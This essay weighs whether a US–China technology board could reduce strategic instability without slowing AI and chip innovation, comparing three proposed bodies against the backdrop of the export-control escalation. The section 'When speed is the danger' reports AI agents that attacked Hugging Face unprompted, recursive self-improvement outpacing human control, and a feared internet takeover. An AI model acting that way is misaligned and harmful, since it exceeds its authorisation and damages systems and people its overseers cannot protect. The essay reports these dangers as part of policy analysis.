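# Can a technology-competition body reduce strategic instability without slowing innovation? The arguments on both sides

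## What is a technology-competition body, and what is it meant to prevent?

A technology-competition body is a standing institution meant to coordinate or manage rivalry between states over strategic technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI) and the advanced chips it runs on. For example, two rival states might be racing each other in both fields. Each limits what the other can buy, and officials on each side worry about what the other will do if it gets ahead. The two governments set up a joint board where officials and engineers meet regularly, announce new rules in advance and discuss disputes. The question is whether the board can make both states safer without slowing either one's progress.

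Paul Triolo and Jing Qian think a technology-competition body can reduce strategic instability without slowing innovation. In July 2026, they proposed a permanent US–China Board of Technology Stability in *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, a paper for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The board would manage the competition without interfering with the technology itself. "Innovation should continue to accelerate," they write.

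A technology-competition body can be one of three kinds. A national council organises a single country to compete, on the model of the US National Security Council, which coordinated military, diplomatic and intelligence decisions in the early Cold War. A shared board, such as the Board of Technology Stability, includes members from rival countries. A multinational technical board brings together specialists from many governments, much as the Financial Stability Board has coordinated national financial regulators since the global financial crisis. Triolo and Qian cite the National Security Council and the Financial Stability Board as precedents, although neither focuses on technology. The choice between these kinds matters for safety because a national council may frighten the country's rival precisely by doing its work well.

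### Stability in the nuclear age

The term "stability" in such proposals comes from nuclear strategy. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that strategists of the 1950s took the word from physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. The disturbance they feared was a surprise attack. Both sides knew that if one could destroy the other's bombers on the ground, it might escape retaliation. Michael Gerson's opening chapter quotes NSC-68, an influential early Cold War policy paper, on the danger that two large atomic arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war".

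Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first appeared in 1960, pictured a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. Either may still shoot, because each suspects that the other is about to shoot out of the same fear. Schelling then put the problem into numbers. Let peace be worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. Striking alone is worth *h*, and suffering an unanswered strike is worth −*h*. Let *P* be the probability that the other side attacks when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *hP*, and attacking is worth *h*(1 − *P*). Waiting is the better choice only while

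*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, the peace holds if there is a 20% chance of a mistaken attack on each side. If the chance is 80%, both sides attack at once, though both would still be better off if neither did. In this model, the peace holds until *P* crosses the threshold and then collapses, so growing fear does not make war gradually more likely.

Under the inequality, governments can make a crisis safer by lowering *P*, through hotlines and better warning, or by lowering *h*, through changes to weapons that leave little to gain from a first strike. Lowering *h* need not mean fewer weapons. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country owns 200, the enemy must fire just over 200 to push the survivors below 100. If it owns 400, the enemy must fire more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than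 2,400. Schelling thought this example too simple to justify arms races, but it shows that stability can increase without disarmament. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), he argued that a country can work with its enemies to prevent surprise attack without giving up its own military policy.

Advocates of a technology board have inherited the idea that rivals can cooperate on safety while they keep building. But Schelling's version relied on the physical fact that a large number of missiles is hard to destroy at once, and nobody can assume that AI has a similar property.

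The word has since taken on broader meanings. James Acton, in a later chapter of the Colby and Gerson volume, reports that Edward Warner, a US arms negotiator, distinguished three senses. The narrowest covers incentives alone, the next means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and the broadest means something like harmonious relations. Acton defends a narrow definition, which is the most useful for judging a board because almost any friendly meeting would count as a success under the broadest. Strategic stability in this narrow sense means that rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up arms out of fear of each other (arms-race stability).

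Some scholars doubt that the concept describes how wars begin. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds little historical evidence that accidents or surprise attacks driven by military technology have been the main causes of modern wars. Most historians now attribute the outbreak of war in 1914 to deliberate political choices, and US diplomatic demands had made war with Japan very likely well before Pearl Harbor. If that is right, a board that clears up misunderstandings would prevent few wars. This is a strong objection, but it is weaker for nuclear-armed states, because even one accidental war between them would be unacceptable.

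### The security dilemma

Arms-race instability has its own cause, the security dilemma, whose best-known account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when what one state does for its own safety makes its rival feel less safe, leaving both worse off. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any country's coast and seize its colonies. Japan therefore had reason to worry about it, whatever the British intended.

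Robert Jervis compared the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, the outcome they all prefer, and a hunter leaves to chase a rabbit only if he doubts that the others will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A technology-competition body that only supplied trustworthy information could solve a Stag Hunt but not a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Jervis notes, however, that indefinite repetition makes the two games much alike.

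In his account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it cooperated while the other defected. His example is the dispute in Washington over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters held that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how much harm losing the race would do, and people who think AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage reason as the supporters did.

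### From warheads to chips

Analysts now apply this vocabulary to technologies that are not themselves weapons. Ford (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, a US State Department paper, calls relations between great powers stable when none expects to gain by using force directly against another. A large technical lead could end that stability. In Ford's extreme case, a country uses cyber, space and precise conventional weapons to cut an opponent's leaders off from their own nuclear forces, so those forces no longer deter attack. In a milder case, the leading country grows bolder in clashes below the nuclear threshold. Ford concedes that such accounts are still speculative.

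Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead can cause harm before anyone has one. Commanders who expect the rival to field AI for early warning or targeting have a reason to field their own before testing it properly. In Schelling's terms, every hasty deployment raises *P*, the chance of an attack that nobody should have launched.

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale abroad of listed goods, software or knowledge, or require a licence for it. They also create a first-mover problem. A control does the most damage before the target has stockpiled or found another supplier, so a government that expects to be cut off has some reason to impose its own controls early. This resembles a first strike only loosely, because an embargo, unlike a missile strike, can be reversed. But a supply cut-off can stop production in both civilian and defence industries, and it gives the other side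 a grievance and a motive to retaliate in kind.

Ford concludes that like-minded countries should coordinate to keep sensitive technology from China. Triolo and Qian have a similar worry about stability but propose a board that would regularly review such controls. This disagreement is a product of the security dilemma, since controls that Washington considers a safeguard look like a threat to Beijing.

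### Controls and counter-controls, 2022–2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rules, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required suppliers to get a licence to ship to any factory in China that made advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. For Chinese-owned factories, officials would presume denial. The Bureau, the department's export-control office, gave mainly military reasons, saying that China used such technology to build advanced weapons and speed up military decisions.

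The US government also had a broader aim. Officials said at a briefing, summarised by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), that the new approach was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Chinese planners could understand this aim correctly and still feel threatened by it, so there was a limit to what better communication alone could have achieved.

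China's strongest response was to restrict mineral exports. It mined 59% of the world's rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's *Trump-Xi Summit*, and makers of chips, electric vehicles and weapons depend on them. From mid-2023 it tightened export controls on one critical mineral after another, beginning with gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Combs (2025), in testimony to a US commission, described these steps as retaliation for US technology controls and tariffs.

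By the end of 2024, China was responding to US export controls within a day. The US government announced new chip and equipment controls on 2 December, and on 3 December China imposed what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called its first outright ban on exports of certain dual-use minerals to the United States. Tariffs then became part of the same exchange. ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* lists new Chinese export controls on five minerals, including tungsten, on 4 February 2025, and on seven rare earths on 4 April, in both cases after US tariffs.

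The sharpest escalation came that autumn. On 29 September the US government introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its licensing requirements to companies majority-owned by listed firms (DLA Piper, 2025). In October China widened its rare-earth controls and applied a 50% ownership test of its own. It also said it would review case by case exports destined for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with 256 layers or more. The newsletter Geopolitechs found these chip descriptions almost identical to the American ones. On 10 October President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff and further export controls. According to a timeline in the Deccan Herald, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said two days later that American officials had asked for a phone call after China's announcement and that Beijing had deferred it.

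Supporters of a standing board can cite that call, but it is limited evidence because a board cannot make anyone answer the phone.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to ease the dispute. China suspended its October measures and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, both for a year, but the status of China's April controls remained ambiguous, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Shipments of rare-earth magnets to the United States averaged 479 tons a month in the first half of 2026, still about 20% below the 2022–2024 average, according to ICAS (2026), a research institute on US–China relations. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

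Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), called the result a "tactical truce" between governments that had each learned how much harm the other could do. The truce resembles mutual deterrence, but Cold War stability required each side to keep its power to retaliate, whereas both countries are now trying to depend less on each other, which would weaken the deterrent if they succeeded. The search for a more durable arrangement led the two governments to agree on a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in 2026, and it also led to the proposal for a technology board.

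### What counts as slowing innovation

Innovation is the development and spread of new technology. The claim that a board would not slow it may be about the pace at the frontier (how soon the best laboratories and chipmakers surpass their own best work), the direction of research (which problems researchers work on), or the spread of results (how quickly other firms and countries can use them).

A body can slow one of these without affecting another. Long-term licences for civilian minerals would help technology spread and have little effect on the frontier. Compulsory tests before the release of a new AI model would delay its spread, and might delay the frontier too if developers had to wait before training the next one. A common programme on biological safety would change the direction of research, perhaps without slowing it. In *What Does It Really Mean to Talk about Tech Competition?*,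 an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yinuo Geng argues that direction is what is really at stake, because governments are taking over from markets in deciding where technology goes.

The spread of technology and the pace of innovation also affect each other. In *Good U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Diplomatic Courier, 2022), Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, distinguishes good competition from bad. In good competition, each country invests heavily to reach the frontier or stay there. In bad competition, a country also tries to hold its rival back by denying it knowledge, inputs or markets. Spence argues that denial shrinks the market innovators can sell to, which reduces the reward for innovating in both countries. He does not estimate this loss, but if it is large, a board that reduced retaliatory controls could speed up innovation. He exempts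 technologies whose main use is military, where he thinks good competition is impossible, so how far his argument applies to AI depends on how wide that exemption becomes.

Managed competition is rivalry that continues under agreed channels, rules and limits on conduct, so that it does not turn into conflict by accident. Technological restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or forgoing the development or deployment of a technology. A hotline is a form of managed competition, while a cap on the size of AI models is a form of restraint. Some measures are both. For example, a promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is a rule of conduct that also forgoes a deployment.

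Such overlaps lead to the first of three disputes about these bodies, which is whether governments can manage a technological rivalry without restraining the technology. The second, among people who think governments can, is whether one institution can serve both stability and innovation, or will sacrifice one when they conflict. The third is whether the body itself could do harm, by making a dangerous race look normal or by giving security agencies lasting power over research.

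## What would the proposed bodies do?

Three published proposals are detailed enough to compare. The newest is the Board of Technology Stability. In 2021, a US commission proposed the Technology Competitiveness Council, which would organise the American government to win the technology competition. In 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed the Geotechnology Stability Board, which would deal with AI crises worldwide.

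### The Board of Technology Stability

Triolo and Qian think governments have fallen behind technology in three ways. One is the integration gap, in which separate offices make the rules for technologies that now depend on one another. A rule on chipmaking equipment affects who can train advanced AI, AI speeds up biotechnology, and computing and weapons both need critical minerals. The officials who write chip rules do not manage the mineral supplies that China might cut off in response.

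The capability gap is a lack of expertise. AI is useful in almost every field, so security now depends on knowing what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Export-control offices lack this expertise, and no single US agency has both the expertise and the authority to cover every field.

The coordination gap is between the people who understand a technology and the people who make decisions about it. Technical agencies cannot direct the rest of the government, and political leaders rarely receive a single assessment covering chips, AI, biotechnology and minerals. Triolo and Qian believe China has the same problem, and they name eight Chinese ministries and agencies involved in technology policy.

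Their main evidence is the history of the October 2022 chip controls. They credit the controls with protecting the most advanced technology, but Chinese manufacturers have since passed several of the original thresholds. US officials have responded case by case, with separate licensing decisions on H200-class AI chips, added controls on the fast memory that such chips need, and repeated "is informed" letters, which tell a company that a particular export requires a licence. This is good evidence that the rules went out of date, but weaker evidence that fragmented government was to blame, because a single well-run office might have set thresholds that became outdated just as quickly.

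The board would have five permanent functions:

- **Integrated assessment.** Before any major technology decision, it would study the effects on other technologies.
- **Export controls.** A standing review would update technical thresholds and weigh what each control costs American companies and their allies.
- **AI governance and biosecurity.** The board would bring the testing of advanced AI models into one framework with cybersecurity and protection against biological, chemical and nuclear misuse.
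- **Supply chains.** It would coordinate policy on critical minerals, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and logistics.
- **Dialogue.** American and Chinese experts would meet regularly to discuss disputes before they became political crises.

The immediate priorities largely repeat this list. Triolo and Qian's summary lists export controls, supply chains, AI governance with biosecurity, and dialogue. The main text adds a fifth priority, building an institution that keeps learning through standing working groups, regular assessments, and contact with industry, universities and allies. It is strange that the summary omits this, since they say it may be the board's most important function.

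The most concrete proposals concern supply chains. Each country could assure the other that the goods it buys will go to civilian users. Trusted companies could get licences more easily, and licences could last for several years. Triolo and Qian argue that China's leverage is more durable because rare-earth processing is concentrated and hard to reproduce elsewhere. American leverage rests on chips, where innovation is spread across many countries and has several technical routes, so a country that loses access to one supplier has strong reasons to find a substitute. If they are right, American leverage may wear out sooner, which would give Washington a reason to bargain early. They would have both sides keep their leverage but use it less erratically.

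The board would have both political and technical leaders. Triolo and Qian suggest the US Treasury Secretary as political head, because the Treasury has a growing role in economic security and international negotiations. That person would set priorities, settle disagreements between departments and oversee the results. A permanent senior technical figure, independent of any department, would turn expert analysis into recommendations. China would appoint a political head with comparable authority, though Triolo and Qian do not suggest an office.

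They also list each side's main participants. The Chinese list includes the ministries of commerce, industry and science, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the health commission and the relevant Party leadership, but no military or intelligence body. The American list includes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A board with these members could discuss a shortage of magnets competently, but it would be poorly equipped to discuss AI in missile warning, where a mistake could start a war.

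### Managing competition and not technology

Triolo and Qian's central claim is that the board would manage competition, not technology. By technology stability they mean "reducing unnecessary instability generated by fragmented governance", and they write that the board "is not intended to stabilize technological progress".

That is a much smaller aim than strategic stability. Some instability does come from poor coordination, as when one office tightens a rule without knowing that another is negotiating. But better coordination would not remove the threat Beijing can see in a deliberate American policy of staying ahead. Under Triolo and Qian's definition, that kind of instability would fall outside the board's task. In their conclusion, however, they describe technology stability as "strategic stability in an era of accelerating technological change", but do not argue that better coordination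 would achieve this.

Whether the board would leave technology alone also depends on what happens after a bad test result. If its experts found that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, they might recommend that the developer hold the model back, which would be a form of technological restraint. Triolo and Qian want safeguards against such misuse but do not say whether these could include a delay.

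### One board or two?

Triolo and Qian propose to set up the board "with the Chinese side", but much of their description fits an American office. The board would protect "genuinely strategic capabilities" while limiting the harm to US innovation, and it would study how China responded to controls. Chinese officials could hardly help decide what to withhold from China. The board would also establish a permanent dialogue with China, which would be odd if it already had Chinese members.

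The most workable reading is that each country would have its own board and the two would meet regularly. Triolo and Qian's request for an "equivalent political lead" in Beijing fits this reading. But the two countries would then share only the dialogue, and most of any reduction in instability between them would have to come from it, because the American board could make Washington's policy more consistent without making it any less alarming to Beijing.

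Triolo and Qian also leave out most of the rules that a shared institution would need. They mention no budget and give no voting rule. If both countries had to agree, either could block a change, and if neither had a vote, the board could only advise. They propose no penalty for breaking a promise and no way to verify that anyone has kept one. The lack of verification is a serious gap for civilian end-use assurances, because a seller cannot easily tell where rare earths or chips go after delivery.

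They also don't say how anyone would know whether the board was working. They do offer tests for export controls, which should preserve American innovation and allied leadership and avoid driving China to build its own suppliers faster. Without a similar test for the board, supporters could credit it for every year without a crisis and blame any crisis on something else.

Some of this vagueness may be tactical, since leaders can endorse an idea more easily than a set of voting rules. Triolo and Qian presented the board as something Trump and Xi could launch at their expected meeting in September 2026. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports a narrower proposal that emerged before the talks, a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security.

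### The Technology Competitiveness Council

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021), an independent US commission, also found in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* that too many offices shared responsibility for technology. But it concluded, more combatively, that the United States should accept the AI competition and "organize to win it". It noted that the White House had separate bodies for security, economics and science, and that none had authority over all three. The President and Vice President had to reconcile the bodies' advice, which left "endless room for gadflies to run the gaps".

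The commission wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council to fill those gaps. Its plan is much more precise than Triolo and Qian's, because the detailed recommendations for *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* include a draft executive order. The Vice President would chair the council. The other members would include the secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the budget director, the US Trade Representative and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would head the staff and run daily business.

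The council's main product would be a National Technology Strategy, due within a year and annually after that. The strategy would compare American industries with those of rivals, identify research that private companies neglect, and recommend export controls, investment screening and counterintelligence to protect the American lead. It would combine what Spence calls good and bad competition.

The council would also coordinate policy across departments and work with the budget director to align their spending with the strategy. That could give it real influence over the direction of research. But it could not tell departments what to do, because under the draft order it "shall not interfere with existing lines of authority". On mainly national security matters, it would have to coordinate with the National Security Council. An advisory committee would include the Assistant to the President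 and up to 16 members from outside the federal government, and would expire after two years unless the President extended it. The commission insisted that it was not asking for a state-directed economy.

China would have no seat on the council. The commission wanted two separate dialogues with Beijing instead:

- **The Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue** would look for joint work on problems such as climate change and public health. It would also deal with complaints about data, supply chains, technical standards and intellectual property. The State Department would lead it with the White House science office.
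- **The Strategic Security Dialogue** would try to prevent accidental escalation. It would be the main forum for discussing AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, including how each country tests them and when it would use them. The commission noted that China had resisted such talks for nearly a decade.

The commission kept these apart to protect the talks on escalation from the politics of the wider relationship. This is a strong objection to the Board of Technology Stability, which would handle crisis communication, chip controls and mineral supplies together. If Beijing walked out over a new chip rule, it might walk out of the crisis channel too. The argument for a single body is that it allows trades between issues. China could offer longer mineral licences in return for a looser chip rule, for example, which would be hard to arrange in two separate dialogues. Such trades are useful in ordinary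 times, but an emergency channel has to keep working even if every other negotiation fails. A combined board would therefore need at least one channel that neither side could suspend in protest, and Triolo and Qian do not propose one.

### What became of the council

In June 2022 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, introduced a bill to create the council by law. Albon (2022), in *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation*, traced it to the commission's report. The bill, *H. R. 8027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), copied the draft order's membership and functions almost word for word. But it left out the advisory committee and the promise not to interfere with existing lines of authority, so the council would have had less outside advice and perhaps more freedom to act.

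The bill died in the House science committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*. Its lead sponsor, Don Bacon, also proposed adding the council to a larger bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54*.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the commission, revived the idea in January 2025. Its memo to the incoming president, *Winning the Race for the Technology Stack of the Future*, asked for a council within the first 100 days. This version would include experts from industry and universities as members and run "red-team" exercises, in which analysts play the rival to find weaknesses in American plans. The memo did not propose dialogue with China, the diplomatic half of the idea that the commission had thought necessary.

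In January 2025 the Trump administration instead set up a President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). The council gives advice and does not coordinate departments.

The closest thing to the commission's council is the "Super Intelligence Force," which Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by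 DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The commission had wanted the Vice President to chair the council, but Trump chose his director of national intelligence to lead the force.

It is also unclear whether the new group is permanent. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, a period that would end in mid-February 2027. The group began by asking the science advisers for a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

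### The Geotechnology Stability Board

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) expected dangerous AI systems to spread to criminals and small groups as well as rival states, and thought private companies understood the technology better than governments did. A body for two governments could not deal with either problem.

They called their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential rules, which financial authorities use to protect the whole financial system as well as individual banks. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a summary from Bremmer's consultancy, defines the aim as reducing risks to global stability before they occur, "without choking off innovation". Such an institution would sit essentially "above" geopolitics, as financial regulation is supposed to do. That is hard to reconcile with Bremmer and Suleyman's own account of the rivalry, in which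 Washington and Beijing both see AI as a zero-sum game. Two countries can both recognise that a banking crisis would hurt them, but they may disagree about whether a powerful new AI model is a danger or an advantage.

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed three institutions, which Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) compares. A scientific panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would establish what AI can do and what risks it poses. An arms-control regime would cover the United States, China and their largest technology companies, and would monitor advanced chips and data centres. The Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would look for weaknesses in the system and coordinate the response to a crisis. It would also stop companies from escaping regulation by moving to a more lenient country.

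Companies would help make the rules. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted them to attend international summits and sign agreements, and argued in the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) that any system that excluded companies would fail. States would keep a final veto, and governments would have to guard against companies that used their role to serve their own interests. That danger is real, and Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when he proposed giving such companies a role.

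The board would have authority to take down an extremely dangerous open model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model. Taking one down is technological restraint because it stops a deployment, but it would mainly limit the technology's spread, since a developer could keep building more advanced models in private.

Taking a model down after its release probably wouldn't work. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves pointed out that AI models are easy to copy, and that Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its launch in March 2023. Once thousands of people have a copy, removing the original does little. To be reliable, the board would have to examine models before release, which would mean a longer delay for every developer it covered. Their principle of precaution also favors review before release, because it puts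 the burden on developers to show that a system is safe enough. The promise not to choke off innovation therefore still allows a good deal of restraint.

Governments show little sign of being ready for such a body. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may have to wait for a crisis, much as the Financial Stability Board was created after the crash of 2007–08. If so, a board meant to prevent the first disaster might be set up only after that disaster had happened.

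### The three designs compared

| | Board of Technology Stability | Technology Competitiveness Council | Geotechnology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | US and Chinese officials, with political and technical heads; unclear whether they share one board | US Vice President, Cabinet secretaries, White House advisers and the top military officer | Technical officials from many countries, working directly with large technology companies |
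| **Powers** | Assesses decisions, reviews export controls and holds a dialogue; agencies keep their authority | Writes a national strategy and coordinates policy and budgets; cannot override departments | Assesses risks, coordinates crisis response and can have dangerous open models taken down |
| **Scope** | AI, chips, biosecurity, critical minerals and supply chains | All critical and emerging technologies, starting with AI | AI-driven threats to global stability; a separate regime monitors chips |
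| **Treatment of the rival** | A counterpart in regular talks | A competitor to stay ahead of, with talks held elsewhere | A participant, with the US–China race left mainly to the separate regime |
| **Promise about innovation** | It "should continue to accelerate" | Government will promote American innovation and protect the US lead | Rules will not choke it off, but developers must show that their systems are safe |

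### One decision under each design

The differences are easier to see in a single decision. The 2022 US rules set a threshold of 18 nanometres for DRAM memory, where a smaller number means a more advanced chip. Suppose Commerce Department officials want to lower it to 15 nanometres. They argue that Chinese factories already make chips between the two figures, so the rule reduces American toolmakers' sales while denying China little.

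A technical working group under the Board of Technology Stability would first check that claim. It would estimate the lost sales, ask allies whether they would change their own rules, and consider how China might respond. The technical head would send a recommendation to the Treasury Secretary, who would settle any dispute between the Commerce and Defense departments. The Commerce Department would still issue the rule. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts about the rule in advance and perhaps ask for longer rare-earth licences in return.

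Whether there is one board or two matters a great deal here. If Chinese officials took part in the technical review, they would have a reason to exaggerate their factories' progress, since a control looks useless once China has passed the technical level it restricts. American engineers would need independent evidence, and the proposal includes no procedure for collecting it. If Chinese officials stayed out of the review, the Americans could speak freely, but Beijing would have to trust a process it could not see. Either way, advance notice would help somewhat, because Chinese planners could prepare for the change without guessing at its purpose.

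In the Technology Competitiveness Council, the Vice President would put the same question to the Cabinet members, who would consider whether the change would help the United States stay ahead. The Commerce Secretary might argue that toolmakers would spend the extra revenue on research, and the Defense Secretary might reply that better memory would help China build military AI. The council would then advise the President. Its members could count Chinese retaliation as an economic cost, but the draft order would not require them to consider whether the decision made China's leaders more or less fearful. Those leaders might learn of the new limit only when the Commerce Department published it, and could complain afterwards in the science and technology dialogue.

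Bremmer and Suleyman would send the question to their arms-control regime, because it concerns hardware. The scientific panel could advise on what the better memory would make possible. American and Chinese negotiators might then agree to relax the limit if inspectors could track the equipment or monitor the data centres that used the chips. This is the only one of the three designs that provides for verification, which would probably make it the slowest. The Geotechnology Stability Board would become involved only if the chips contributed to a wider danger, for example by making it easier to train a harmful model and release it openly.

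None of these bodies could make the decision final. According to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), members of Congress were trying in November 2026 to tighten the limits on AI chips, while Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the government to enforce the existing ones. Triolo and Qian's plan would put the Treasury Secretary in charge of the American side. Even if he promised China a looser threshold after months of review, Congress could still pass a law tightening it.

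## Can rivalry be managed without restraining the technology?

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin made the classic case that rivals can make each other safer without giving up weapons. They used "arms control" for any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, made it less violent if it came, or cut the cost of preparing for it. This could be a treaty to scrap missiles, a hotline, or a deal under which both sides built more of a missile that was hard to destroy. Schelling and Halperin left open whether the best measures would shrink armed forces, enlarge them or only change how governments deployed them.

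Enemies have a reason to agree to such things because one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain. *The Future of Arms Control*, a journal article of the same period, starts from this point and adds that cooperation need not reduce the level of arms.

This kind of cooperation is also easier to agree on than a cap on the technology. A government can install a hotline without trusting its rival or inspecting its rival's laboratories. A cap requires both, and whichever country is ahead will think it favours the other. Faster progress may even improve stability if it produces better warning systems or better defences against cyberattack.

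Triolo and Qian apply this reasoning to technology policy. They trace much of the escalation between the US and China to fragmented government. They think talks between the two countries are reactive too, moving from one dispute over tariffs or minerals to the next. They argue that the two governments could avoid much of the escalation by explaining their intentions early and studying side effects before acting. They expect early success to depend more on coordination than on new regulations, and none of these steps would limit what a laboratory may build.

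This is a good argument about surprise and confusion, but it goes further than Schelling and Halperin did. They held that stability does not always require limits on weapons, and left the choice open because it depends on the weapon. Triolo and Qian rule out in advance any slowing of the technology. Yet they cite nuclear arms control as a precedent for new institutions, and some of its best-known agreements limited weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, capped the number of missile interceptors each superpower could deploy.

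### When speed is the danger

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that the pace of AI progress has itself become dangerous, and gave two reasons in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He warned that, left unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

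Better relations between Washington and Beijing would not remove either danger. Two governments that trusted each other completely could still lose control of their own systems. Such a loss of control could cause strategic instability, even though it is not itself instability in the narrow sense. If runaway American agents broke into the network of a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether someone in Washington had ordered the attack.

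Amodei thinks that proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that today's models can, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. His reasoning about 2023 also weakens his case somewhat, because if the worst faults of future models appear only in those models, extra time with the present ones will help less than he hopes.

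Companies and governments that want to slow down also face a collective problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On this view, a body that only managed the competition would leave that pressure in place.

### Six causes of instability

Whether management is enough depends on what is causing the instability. Six causes come up repeatedly in the debate, and they need different remedies.

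| Cause | Remedy | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Misread signals | Hotlines, advance notification, exchanges of data | None |
| Sudden export rules | Advance notice and regular reviews | None, and technology may spread faster |
| Supply cut-offs | Long licences, stockpiles, second suppliers | None at the frontier, though stockpiles cost money |
| Accidents with military AI | Testing, human approval, rules for encounters | Delays some military deployments |
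| Rushed deployment | A minimum testing period for both sides | Delays releases, and the frontier too if training must wait |
| Expected decisive advantage | Shared assessments if the fear is exaggerated; verified limits if it is well founded | Little in the first case, possibly a great deal in the second |

The case for managing rivalry without restraining the technology is strongest when the danger comes from misread signals. Suppose Chinese analysts notice that the US military has suddenly taken over a large commercial data centre. It could be preparing a cyberattack or running an exercise. If the US had announced an exercise the week before, the innocent explanation would be more believable, and a hotline would let Chinese officials ask. Such confidence-building measures reduce fear without limiting what either side may build. They do nothing when one side is right that the other has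 hostile intentions.

The US Commerce Department could also easily make export rules less sudden by giving, say, three months' notice of each new control. Officials could then negotiate before the control took effect, and companies could adjust their plans. But buyers could also stockpile. A Chinese factory that normally buys ten machines a month could order several years' supply before the deadline. Notice would therefore mainly weaken the control, not innovation, and a government that wants the control to hurt will be reluctant to give it. Triolo and Qian want policy to be more predictable, but they also want "continuous adaptation" of technical thresholds. These aims are difficult to reconcile because companies can't easily plan around a rule that officials may revise at any time, even if each revision is sensible.

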